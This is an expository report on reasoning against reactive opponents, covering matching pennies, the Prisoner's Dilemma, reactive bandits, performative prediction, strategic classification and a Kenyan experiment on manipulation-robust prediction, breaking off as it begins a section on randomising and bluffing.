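# Counterfactual reasoning against an opponent, and how it differs from optimising a passive environment

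## What changes when the environment is an opponent?

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Every deliberate choice involves some of it, because a person choosing between two options has to consider what each would lead to, even though she will take only one. If the rest of the world does not adjust to how she decides, she only has to work out what each action leads to and take the best. If she faces an intelligent opponent, she also has to ask what the opponent would do if she chose differently, or were the sort of person who would. For example, a poker player who never bluffs soon finds that the others fold whenever she bets heavily. They are responding to her way of playing, so to do better she has to ask how they would respond to a different one.

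Researchers in game theory, philosophical decision theory and learning theory (the study of how a program can improve through experience) all address that added question but disagree about it. Most of their shared vocabulary comes from game theory. In an open-access textbook, Bonanno (2015) traces the field to the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo, in 1913, and John von Neumann, in 1928, and says the breakthrough came with the book von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

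### The vocabulary, and two games

In a game, each player chooses from a set of *actions*. The players' choices together determine an outcome, and a *payoff* is a number that expresses how much a player values that outcome. Game theorists' payoffs include everything the player cares about, so they can differ from the prizes. Bonanno's example is a British television show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, the thief gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own money, she should steal, since she gains by it if Steven splits and loses nothing by it if he steals. But Bonanno points out that if she values fairness enough to rank the even split first, and would rather Steven won something than nobody did, she should split by the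 same reasoning.

A *strategy*, or policy, is a complete rule for what a player would do in every situation they could face, including those that never arise. In chess, advancing the king's pawn is a single action, while a strategy gives a move for every position. A *mixed strategy* picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. A *best response* is the strategy that does best for a player given what the others do. A set of strategies, one for each player, is an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, when each is a best response to the rest. In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, whatever one gains the other loses.

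Matching pennies is one of the smallest zero-sum games. Two players each lay down a coin at the same time. The agent wins if the coins match, and the opponent wins if they differ. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell here is an equilibrium, because in each one the loser would have done better by turning their coin over. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Against an opponent who does this, either action earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by switching.

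The Prisoner's Dilemma is a different sort of conflict. According to *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher framed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Tucker later added the prison sentences and the name. Each of two prisoners can keep silent (cooperate) or betray the other (defect), and neither learns the other's choice before making their own.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
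|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Here that reads 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. Defecting is the best response to a cooperator (3 beats 2) and to a defector (1 beats 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The players' payoffs add up to 4, 3 or 2 depending on the cell, so the game is not zero-sum and their aims conflict only in part.

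That argument for defecting depends on holding the opponent's action fixed while changing the agent's. One of the main disagreements between the theories is whether an agent is entitled to do this.

### What the environment responds to

Some environments are unaffected by what the agent does. A farmer who plants wheat instead of barley changes how much the rain benefits her, but doesn't affect the rain itself. Other environments respond to the agent's actions. A door opens when someone pushes it, and a car skids when the driver brakes on ice. A chess program that looks up its replies in a fixed table is also of this second kind, even if it wins every game, because its replies depend only on the moves on the board and not on the plan behind them. In a third kind of environment, the response depends on the agent's strategy itself. This report calls the third kind *reactive* and the other two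 *passive*. An opponent is a reactive part of the environment with its own aims, which at least partly oppose the agent's.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish passive environments from reactive ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, where the next state and the reward depend, possibly with some randomness, on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let both also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. They call the result a Newcomblike decision process, after a philosophical puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices.

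Their leading example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers want to know whether it should drive carefully or aggressively, so they have it pick a style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks like the better choice. Then the manufacturer sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off, as human drivers have reportedly done to timid self-driving cars already. Journeys become much longer and part of the safety gain disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of a careful *action* by a car whose policy was to choose a style at random, but the manufacturer needed to know the effect of a careful *policy*.

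The other drivers in this example need not be rational or even hostile, and Bell and colleagues state that their model does not assume rational responses. Opponents are therefore only one kind of reactive environment. Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises, but Bell and colleagues show that in some Newcomblike processes every optimal policy randomises.

Other papers draw the same distinction, sometimes under other names. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes actors who respond to an agent's policy "rather than merely to its realized actions", such as users of a recommendation system who adapt to what they know of its habits. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies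 environments that can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would hypothetically do. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses the word "reactive" differently, for an environment whose outputs depend on the agent's actions, which makes it passive in the sense used here.

### A slot machine that reacts

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, to examine how an outside observer could tell that an environment responds to strategy. In each round the machine places a reward behind exactly one arm, and the agent collects it by pulling that arm. The paper compares two strategies over 1,000 rounds. The agent either tosses a fair coin each time to choose an arm, or pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Under both strategies it pulls each arm about half the time, so counting the pulls of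 each arm would hardly distinguish them.

The machine has a default placement Q: the reward lies behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. A reactive machine shifts away from this default according to the formula

P(z) = Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)) / N.

Here z is the arm that holds the reward, U(z) is the payoff the agent can expect from its current strategy if the reward is there, and N is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how friendly or hostile the machine is. At zero the machine keeps to its default; a positive β moves the reward towards the arm the agent is likely to pull, and a negative β moves it away. Ortega and Legg derive the formula from a trade-off between raising or lowering the agent's expected payoff and staying close to the default. The penalty for departing from the default is the Kullback–Leibler divergence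 between the new placement and the old, and it weighs less the further β is from zero.

The coin-tosser picks each arm with equal probability, so U(z) is 0.5 for both placements. The exponential factor is therefore the same for both and cancels, leaving the machine's placement probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6 whatever its attitude. The agent expects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

The agent that follows a fixed order is certain to pull arm 1 in the first half. U is then 1 if the reward is behind arm 1 and 0 if it is not, and the chance of a win becomes 0.4e^β / (0.4e^β + 0.6). With β = 1 this is 1.087 / 1.687, or about 0.64. In the second half the default favours the agent, and the corresponding figure is 0.80. The average over both halves is 0.72. The same steps for the other machines give these expected rewards per round:

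| Machine | β | Coin tosses | Fixed order, arm 1 half | Fixed order, arm 2 half | Fixed order, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Ortega and Legg point to the sum of the two arms' success rates as a sign of whether the placement depends on the agent's strategy. If it didn't, the rates would add up to one, as 0.40 and 0.60 do. They add up to about 1.45 for the friendly machine and about 0.25 for the very adversarial one.

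For the agent, this is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns an average of 0.5 against even the worst machine. It also earns only 0.5 against the friendly one, where a predictable player would have earned 0.72. Whether the agent should randomise therefore depends on which machine it faces.

In a further experiment in the paper, the agent's best strategy depends on the machine's attitude, even though the default reward distributions stay the same. The machine now has four arms with normally distributed rewards, and the arm with the highest average is also the least variable. If the machine is indifferent, the agent should pull the arm with the highest average. An adversarial machine lowers the rewards of whichever arms the agent favours, so the agent has to mix between arms. If the machine is friendly, the agent should again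 settle on one arm, but as β grows the best choice becomes an arm with a lower average and a wider spread, because the machine can shift a wide distribution more easily.

The model is limited because it contains only one payoff function, the agent's, which the environment acts to raise or lower. This can describe a friend or a pure enemy, but not the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He defects because he prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2, and harms the agent only as a side effect. Predicting what he will do requires knowing his payoffs too.

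### The test for a reactive environment

Ortega and Legg draw a general test from the model. Let π be the agent's strategy, x the action it takes and z the environment's move. The environment is reactive if I(π; z | x) > 0, where I(π; z | x) is the conditional mutual information: how much z reveals about π to someone who already knows x.

The condition "given x" is needed because even a door's behaviour is evidence about the strategy of the person in front of it, since people who intend to go through tend to push. Once an observer knows whether the person pushed, the door's behaviour gives no further information about the strategy, so the mutual information is zero. The adversarial slot machine is different. In a round where the agent pulled arm 1, the probability that the reward was there was 0.40 if the agent had chosen the arm by tossing a coin, but 0.20 if it was bound to pull arm 1.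 The action is the same in both cases but the machine's behaviour differs, so the machine must have had access to something besides the action. Ortega and Legg suggest that this access might come from past experience of the agent or from "spying".

The trace can be faint. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be a coin-tosser, a player who always pulls arm 1 or a player who always pulls arm 2. The mutual information for the adversarial machine is then about 0.036 bits a round, compared with the full bit that would settle a yes-or-no question, so an observer would need many rounds to be confident.

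Outside the model, a positive test result shows that the environment has access to the strategy only if no other factor influences both. For example, a man might read the forecast and decide how often to carry an umbrella that week. His strategy then carries information about the rain, even after one knows whether he took the umbrella today, although the weather has no access to his strategy. A tester can rule out this kind of explanation by assigning strategies at random, but that is not always possible with a strategy already in use.

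The other difficulty is deciding what counts as the action. An opponent who has worked out a player's habits by watching her for a hundred rounds is, strictly, responding to a hundred past actions. He is reactive if we condition only on her present action, but the dependence may vanish if we condition on the whole history. Ortega and Legg define their environments for a single round, and they note that learning an environment's attitude from repeated play takes extra assumptions, for instance that the attitude stays constant. Either way, a different strategy would in time meet different replies, which is what matters to a player deciding how to play from now on.

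### Is an opponent simply a harder problem?

Computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they need as they grow, seems at first to distinguish planning from playing by difficulty. In planning alone, the question is whether some plan works. Many such questions are in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, given items with weights and values, is there a selection to pack in a bag that is under a certain weight and over a certain value? Finding such a selection may take a long time, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding up its weights and values.

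Deciding whether a player can force a win in a zero-sum game involves more layers. The player needs a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every reply to that, and so on to the end, the player wins. Problems of this form are typical of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether a player can force a win in Reversi, generalised to boards of any size. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains much harder problems. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes a result by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer that links these games to PSPACE. They showed that PSPACE is exactly the class of problems that can be expressed as deciding who wins a zero-sum game in which both players see everything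 and the number of moves grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

A lone planner can plan far ahead because nobody is trying to upset the plan. A player can rely on a plan only as far as the opponent cannot interfere, and must check each step for a reply that would wreck it. Designing a lock differs from designing a bridge in the same way, because the designer has to plan for someone who will try to pick the lock.

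However, the analogy fails to distinguish an opponent from a passive environment, as a result older than Feigenbaum's survey shows. "Games Against Nature" (1985), by Christos Papadimitriou, replaces one of the two players with a coin. The remaining player sets the first variable of a logical formula, a coin toss sets the second, the player sets the third after seeing the toss, and so on. The problem is to decide whether the player can make the formula true with probability at least one half. The coin tosses do not respond to the player's strategy or even to the player's actions, so the environment is as passive as it could be. Yet the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Feigenbaum describes the finding as showing that, for games of this kind, playing against nature is just as hard as playing against an evenly matched opponent. Feigenbaum also reports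 that, in general, it is PSPACE-hard to approximate the player's best chance of success, even very loosely.

A plan that has to allow for coin tosses is a tree rather than a list of steps. It has a branch for each way the coins might fall, so after thirty tosses there are over a billion branches. Bag-packing is in NP because a proposed solution can be written down and checked quickly, and a plan this large can't be. The difficulty comes from the alternation of choices with events outside the player's control, whether an opponent or a coin determines those events.

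Planning can be computationally hard without an opponent or even any randomness. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that, for plans that may loop, deciding whether a successful plan exists is PSPACE-complete in both deterministic and random domains. The domain in the hardness proof has only one available action, which the plan repeats until it reaches the goal or runs forever, so there is almost nothing to decide.

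Having an opponent does not fix a problem's complexity at PSPACE either. Matching pennies has a payoff table with four cells and is easy to solve. Feigenbaum describes games in which the players do not see everything that happens but remember all that they have seen and done. The problems these games can express are exactly those in EXP, the class solvable in exponential time. If the player trying to win can also forget, while the other remembers at least everything it has seen and done, the class becomes NEXP, which is at least as large as EXP. These classes describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, not how hard a particular problem is. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (2020) notes that the PSPACE-completeness of Papadimitriou's games does not rule out algorithms that improve on brute force.

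A passive environment and an opponent differ in which possible replies the player has to worry about. Suppose the environment makes one of two moves at each of ten points in a plan, and the plan succeeds against all but one of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves. If fair coin flips decide the moves, the plan fails about once in a thousand attempts, and most people would be happy to use it. An opponent who knows the plan and wants it to fail will choose the losing sequence every time.

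## Can an opponent's choice be treated as one more uncertain event?

A player who cannot rule out the reply that would ruin her plan can still estimate how likely it is. A farmer who does not know whether the summer will be dry does the same when he gives a dry summer a probability, works out how each crop would do on average, and plants the best one. Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should likewise put a probability on each move the others might make and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they measure how strongly the player believes the others will make each move.

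In matching pennies, suppose the agent thinks the opponent will play heads with probability 0.6. Playing heads then earns her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 on average, and playing tails earns −0.2, so she should play heads. The calculation uses neither the opponent's payoffs nor an equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey concluded that some of game theory's usual distinctions, such as those between two-player and many-player games or between zero-sum and other games, matter less than they seem to. The agent needs only a forecast of her opponents' moves, however many opponents there are and whatever their aims. Whether she plays once or repeatedly matters more, presumably because repeated play gives her evidence for the forecast.

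*Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) reports Kadane and Larkey's view that no standard of Bayesian rationality specifies what a player should believe about other people's choices. On this view, the player arrives at the figure of 0.6 by judging questions of fact, such as whether the others are rational and whether they think she is.

### Harsanyi's objection and the regress

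The game theorist John Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that treating an opponent's choice as one more uncertain event ignores useful information. Game theory studies what rational action is when all the players expect each other to act rationally, and a player who ignores that expectation predicts her opponent's choice less accurately than she could. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player who knows her opponent's payoffs and knows he is rational should be almost certain that he will defect, however little she has seen of his play.

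A Bayesian can accept the example, since the proposal lets the agent use what she knows about the opponent. She will differ from Harsanyi only in treating the opponent's rationality as a hypothesis that could be false, rather than as part of the problem's description. Harsanyi also made the weaker claim that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect each other to be completely rational. That claim is compatible with most of what Kadane and Larkey wanted.

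However, mutual rationality does not always produce a forecast so easily. In matching pennies, an agent who wins by matching her opponent's coin will play heads if she expects heads. If he foresees this, he will play tails, so she should play tails too. If he foresees that, he will play heads, and she is back where she started. Each player's forecast depends on the other's, and an equilibrium ends this regress by requiring forecasts that stay correct when everyone knows them. The only such forecast in matching pennies gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so she has no reason to prefer either. Other games have several such forecasts. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and neither can work out which it will be just from knowing that the other is rational.

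### Stopping the regress at a chosen depth

Adversarial risk analysis is a way to forecast an opponent's choice without assuming an equilibrium. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes it as a decision-theoretic alternative to classical game theory. The analyst advises only one player. She assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning, then works out what he would do in each case to get probabilities for his moves.

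One way to model an opponent's reasoning is to fix how many steps it has. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) applies this to two bidders, Brenda and Charles, in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Brenda reasons at level 2, so she assumes that Charles is at level 1 and that he assumes she is at level 0.

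In an example with made-up amounts, Brenda supposes that Charles expects her to bid anything from $0 to $150 with equal probability. If he values the item at v and bids b, he wins with probability b/150, and his expected gain (v − b) · b/150 is largest when he bids half of v. Brenda doesn't know v but thinks it is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200, so she expects him to bid between $50 and $100. She values the item at $130, so her expected gain from a bid of b in that range is (130 − b) · (b − 50)/50. This is largest at $90, where she wins four times in five and gains $32 on average. If she had thought that Charles bids at random between $0 and $200, she would have bid $65, which wins only three times in ten against the level-1 Charles and gains her $19.50 on average.

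The method also requires less of the analyst than Bayesian game theory, the standard theory of games in which players are unsure about each other. That theory usually assumes that all players start from the same probabilities and know that they do, a premise that *Insider threat modeling* (2019) calls unrealistic. In a basic game with n players who move at the same time, adversarial risk analysis needs n − 1 probability distributions, while Bayesian game theory needs n × (n − 1), so a five-player game needs 4 distributions instead of 20.

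The weak point is the choice of depth. Suppose that a level-0 player on either side of matching pennies leans towards heads. A level-1 agent then plays heads. She plays tails at levels 2 and 3, heads at levels 4 and 5, and keeps switching every two levels after that. She can also assign probabilities to several depths. If she thinks the opponent is equally likely to be at level 0, playing heads with probability 0.6, or at level 1, certain to play tails, she forecasts heads with probability 0.3 and plays tails. But an opponent at level 3 or 4 would play heads and beat her. The regress stops only because she chose a depth at which to stop it, and her advantage lasts only if she judged the opponent's depth correctly.

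### When one forecast is enough

The auction suits the Bayesian proposal because the bids are sealed. Charles cannot see Brenda's bid before he makes his own, so the probabilities of his bids are the same whatever she is considering, and she can use one forecast to compare all her options. She evaluates each action x by the sum over his moves z of P(z) · u(x, z), where P(z) is the probability of z and u is her payoff. This method requires that P(z) not depend on x.

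If the opponent can observe the decision, or learns how the agent makes decisions, P(z) is no longer fixed. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) starts from the simplest measure of risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The paper notes that if an intelligent adversary watches the decision maker and responds, this probability has to be conditioned on the decision maker's actions. If the adversary responds to the decision maker's whole strategy π, the decision maker needs P(z | π), a separate forecast for each strategy she might adopt.

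Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation*, make the same criticism of standard causal models. Such a model predicts the effect of an intervention by changing the few probabilities that the intervention directly controls and keeping the others fixed. Ramiah and colleagues observe that this works in many medical and public health problems but is usually inappropriate for military and criminal ones, where people may react intelligently to frustrate the intervention. They add a model of the adversary's aims, capabilities and knowledge so that the defender can also predict his reaction. Their examples involve an adversary who wants to get an agent into a friendly state.

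A made-up example with two border crossings shows how much an adversary's reaction can matter. In the past, 80 of every 100 infiltrators used the northern crossing, where guards caught 10% of them, and 20 used the southern one, where guards caught 30%, so 86 got through. The government can strengthen the northern guard so that it catches 60%. If the adversary doesn't hear about the change, he will keep to his old routes and 46 will get through. If he does, he will send everyone south and 70 will get through. A government that thinks there is a 75% chance of his hearing should expect 64 to get through. That is 22 fewer than before, whereas a forecast based on the old routes would be 40 fewer.

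The government can still treat the adversary's route as an uncertain event. But it needs separate forecasts for the old and new guard arrangements, and its records cover only the old one.

### Forecasts from data gathered under an old strategy

The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem for economic policy in a 1976 paper, and his argument is now called the Lucas critique. As Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) summarise it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, historical patterns can change when policy changes. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment has tended to fall when prices rose unexpectedly fast, because firms mistook the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods and hired more workers. A government that sees this pattern might keep inflation high to keep unemployment low. Once firms and workers know about the policy, they expect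 the higher prices and allow for them in wages, so the extra hiring stops.

The statisticians in this story may have measured the pattern perfectly. More data of the same kind would only give them a more precise estimate of how people behave under the old policy. The manufacturer of careful self-driving cars was in the same position, because its trial measured how other drivers treat a car whose style they cannot predict. Björkegren and colleagues also cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

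### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning relies on past data, so it runs into the same difficulty. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of it. Suppose a bank trains a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and training produces a list of numbers, θ, that determines the program's rule. Ordinary methods assume that future cases come from one fixed probability distribution, but in performative prediction they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the rule the bank uses. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) treats this dependence as what separates the subject from standard supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

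A *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly rule θ does on a case z. Researchers call the average loss of a rule on the cases that it brings about itself its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ).

θ appears here twice, because changing the rule changes both the predictions and the cases. A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other rule would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produces. A bank with a stable rule could collect new data, retrain its program and get the same rule back, so it might easily think it had found the best rule.

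Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable rule need not be optimal. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces a probability q that the coin will land heads, and the announcement changes the true probability to p = 0.3 + 0.5q. The penalty is the squared difference between q and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1q. The only stable forecast is 0.6, because announcing 0.6 makes the true probability 0.6, and its average penalty is 0.24. But the penalty falls as q rises, so the optimal forecast is 1. The coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, so the forecast is wrong, but the average penalty is 0.20 because the coin has become more predictable, which more than offsets the inaccuracy.

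Retraining leads her away from this optimum. If she announces 1 and sees heads 80% of the time, she will correct her forecast to 0.8. The coin then lands heads 70% of the time, so she announces 0.7, then 0.65, moving towards 0.6. Each correction fits the latest data better than the previous forecast did, but it also raises the penalty, from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.23, 0.235 and on towards 0.24. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the general pattern as a loop of training and shifting data that keeps a suboptimal model in use throughout, and contrasts it with methods that try to anticipate the shift.

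Sometimes no single forecast stays accurate once it is published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines forecasts that remain valid even though they influence events, and notes that predictions can be *self-negating*, meaning the outcome moves away from whatever the forecaster publishes. Suppose a road jams whenever the published chance of a jam is below one half, because drivers then use it, and stays clear otherwise. Any single forecast will be badly wrong. But if the forecaster picks at random each day between announcing 49% and 51%, the road jams on about half the days. Her average squared error is about 0.26, close to the 0.25 that the best constant forecast, 50%, would have scored on the same outcomes.

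A random mixture of rules can therefore be almost stable where no single rule is. In 2026 Farina and Perdomo showed that one can always efficiently compute a mixture as close to stable as one likes, however the data respond to the rule. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes their result and explores ways to find such a mixture with few deployments, which matters because each deployment means trying out a rule on real people. Stability still depends only on how rules compare on the data that the mixture has produced, so someone with a stable mixture, like the coin forecaster at 0.6, may be doing worse than she would with a rule she has never tried.

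### A pass mark that applicants can game

Unlike the coin, the people in *strategic classification* have aims of their own, and they change the information a decision rule uses in order to get a better decision. Suppose a college wants to admit everyone who has merit, defined as a score of at least 10 without any tricks. There are 100 applicants at each whole score from 6 to 13, so 400 of them have merit. Applicants can raise their scores without gaining merit, such as by paying for coaching in exam technique, at a cost of 1 per point. Passing is worth 2 to each applicant, so they will buy up to two points if that is enough to pass.

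If nobody bought points, a cut-off of 10 would admit exactly the right people. Once applicants know the cut-off, those with scores of 8 and 9 buy enough points to reach it.

| Cut-off | Original scores that pass | Admitted without merit | Points bought by applicants without merit | Points bought by applicants with merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 and above | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 and above | 100 | 200 | 100 |
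| 12 | 10 and above | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Suppose the college starts with a cut-off of 10 and later learns which applicants deserved to pass. In its records, 300 people scored exactly 10, and only 100 of them were deserving. The best cut-off for those records is 11, which would turn away those 100 but also the 200 undeserving applicants. When the college adopts 11, the applicants adjust again, and all the deserving ones get in along with 100 undeserving ones. No cut-off would produce fewer than 100 mistakes on the new records, so the college has no reason to change its rule, even though a cut-off of 12 would produce none once applicants adjusted to it.

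The cut-off of 12 imposes a cost on deserving applicants rather than on the college. Applicants buy 300 points in total under each of the three rules, but under this one the deserving applicants buy all of them. Those with an original score of 10 spend as much as passing is worth to them.

Retraining could also undo this rule. With the cut-off at 12, everyone scoring 12 or more has merit, nobody scoring 9 or less does, and nobody scores in between. A cut-off of 10 fits those records equally well and looks more lenient, but if the college switched to it, 200 undeserving applicants would get in again. Björkegren and colleagues similarly point out that a standard method trained on data from a rule that already allows for gaming may replace that good rule with a different one.

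Researchers describe the data in such cases in two ways that seem to conflict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) says that strategic classification deals with changes in people's features and assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) says that gaming changes the relation itself. In the college example, the right description depends on which score is meant. An original score of 10 always indicates merit. A visible score of 10, which is all the college sees, also indicated merit until the college announced its cut-off, but afterwards only a third of the applicants with that score had it.

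It could solve its problem by raising the cut-off because every applicant faced the same costs. Now suppose that gaming costs half the applicants at each score only 0.5 per point, so they can raise their scores by up to four points. A cut-off of 12 then admits 100 undeserving applicants with low gaming costs, and a cut-off of 14 rejects 100 deserving applicants with high gaming costs. Every cut-off results in at least 100 mistakes, because a high score may now reflect either merit or low gaming costs.

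Even when the costs are known, no existing method can quickly find a nearly optimal rule in general, according to a 2016 result by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that Björkegren and colleagues report. An efficient method does exist for certain kinds of cost.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested with real people whether a rule that anticipates gaming does better. Lenders in Kenya often use an algorithm to decide how much to lend based on how the applicant uses their phone, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people according to predictions of their characteristics.

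In their model, a person has a natural level x₀ of some behaviour, such as the number of calls they make in a week. If the rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, and moving away from the natural level to x costs ½c(x − x₀)², then the person does best by choosing x = x₀ + β/c. An ordinary rule predicts the outcome y from x₀, as if behaviour would stay the same. The "strategy-robust" rule chooses its base payment α and its rate β to minimise the average of

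[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]².

The rate β appears a second time inside the brackets because it affects behaviour. If c were the same for everybody, everybody would shift by the same amount, and the researchers could correct for the shift by lowering α. As with the college, most of the difficulty arises because some people can game the rule more easily than others.

The approach outperformed retraining in a simulation. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining it on the new behaviour reduced the error to about 1,500, but retraining it again brought back almost the original rule and error. After a thousand rounds, the regression was still switching between two kinds of rule. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 7.3 on the training data, far higher than the regression's, but only 6.9 once people responded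 to it.

In the experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they received a flat payment, which let the researchers observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These payments showed how hard each behaviour was to change. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

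In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user was, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, and either kept the rule hidden or disclosed it. Participants who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn them. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), nobody faced a hidden rule for a characteristic after seeing a disclosed rule for the same one, which limited what people could carry over from earlier weeks.

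The standard rule for income paid more for making calls and for receiving texts, and less for sending texts. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, reduced the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters, and replaced received texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. The table gives the typical gap, in dollars and across all characteristics, between what the rules paid people and what the researchers would have paid them had those characteristics been known.

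| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, no incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule instead produced an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule (about 8% in the 2020 version of the study). When participants could see the rules, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was 5% and not statistically significant (p = 0.495). The strategy-robust rule's small advantage when hidden was not significant either.

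The experiment supports the general approach better than it supports the exact numbers. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence between people, so neither rule was very accurate to begin with. The model also overestimated how much gaming would hurt the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 after disclosure when the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust rule, its prediction of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13.

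Measuring how hard it was for people to game the rules took weeks of paid experiments with willing participants, and few opponents would agree to take part. Björkegren and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, rules built from these guesses still predicted one of two characteristics substantially better than standard rules did, and the other very slightly worse.

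## Why would a rational player randomise or bluff?

In the Kenyan experiment, the standard rule did worse once participants could see it, because they could work out which behaviour it rewarded. A player can sometimes prevent this kind of exploitation by choosing partly at random, because even an opponent who knows the strategy then can't tell what the player will do next.

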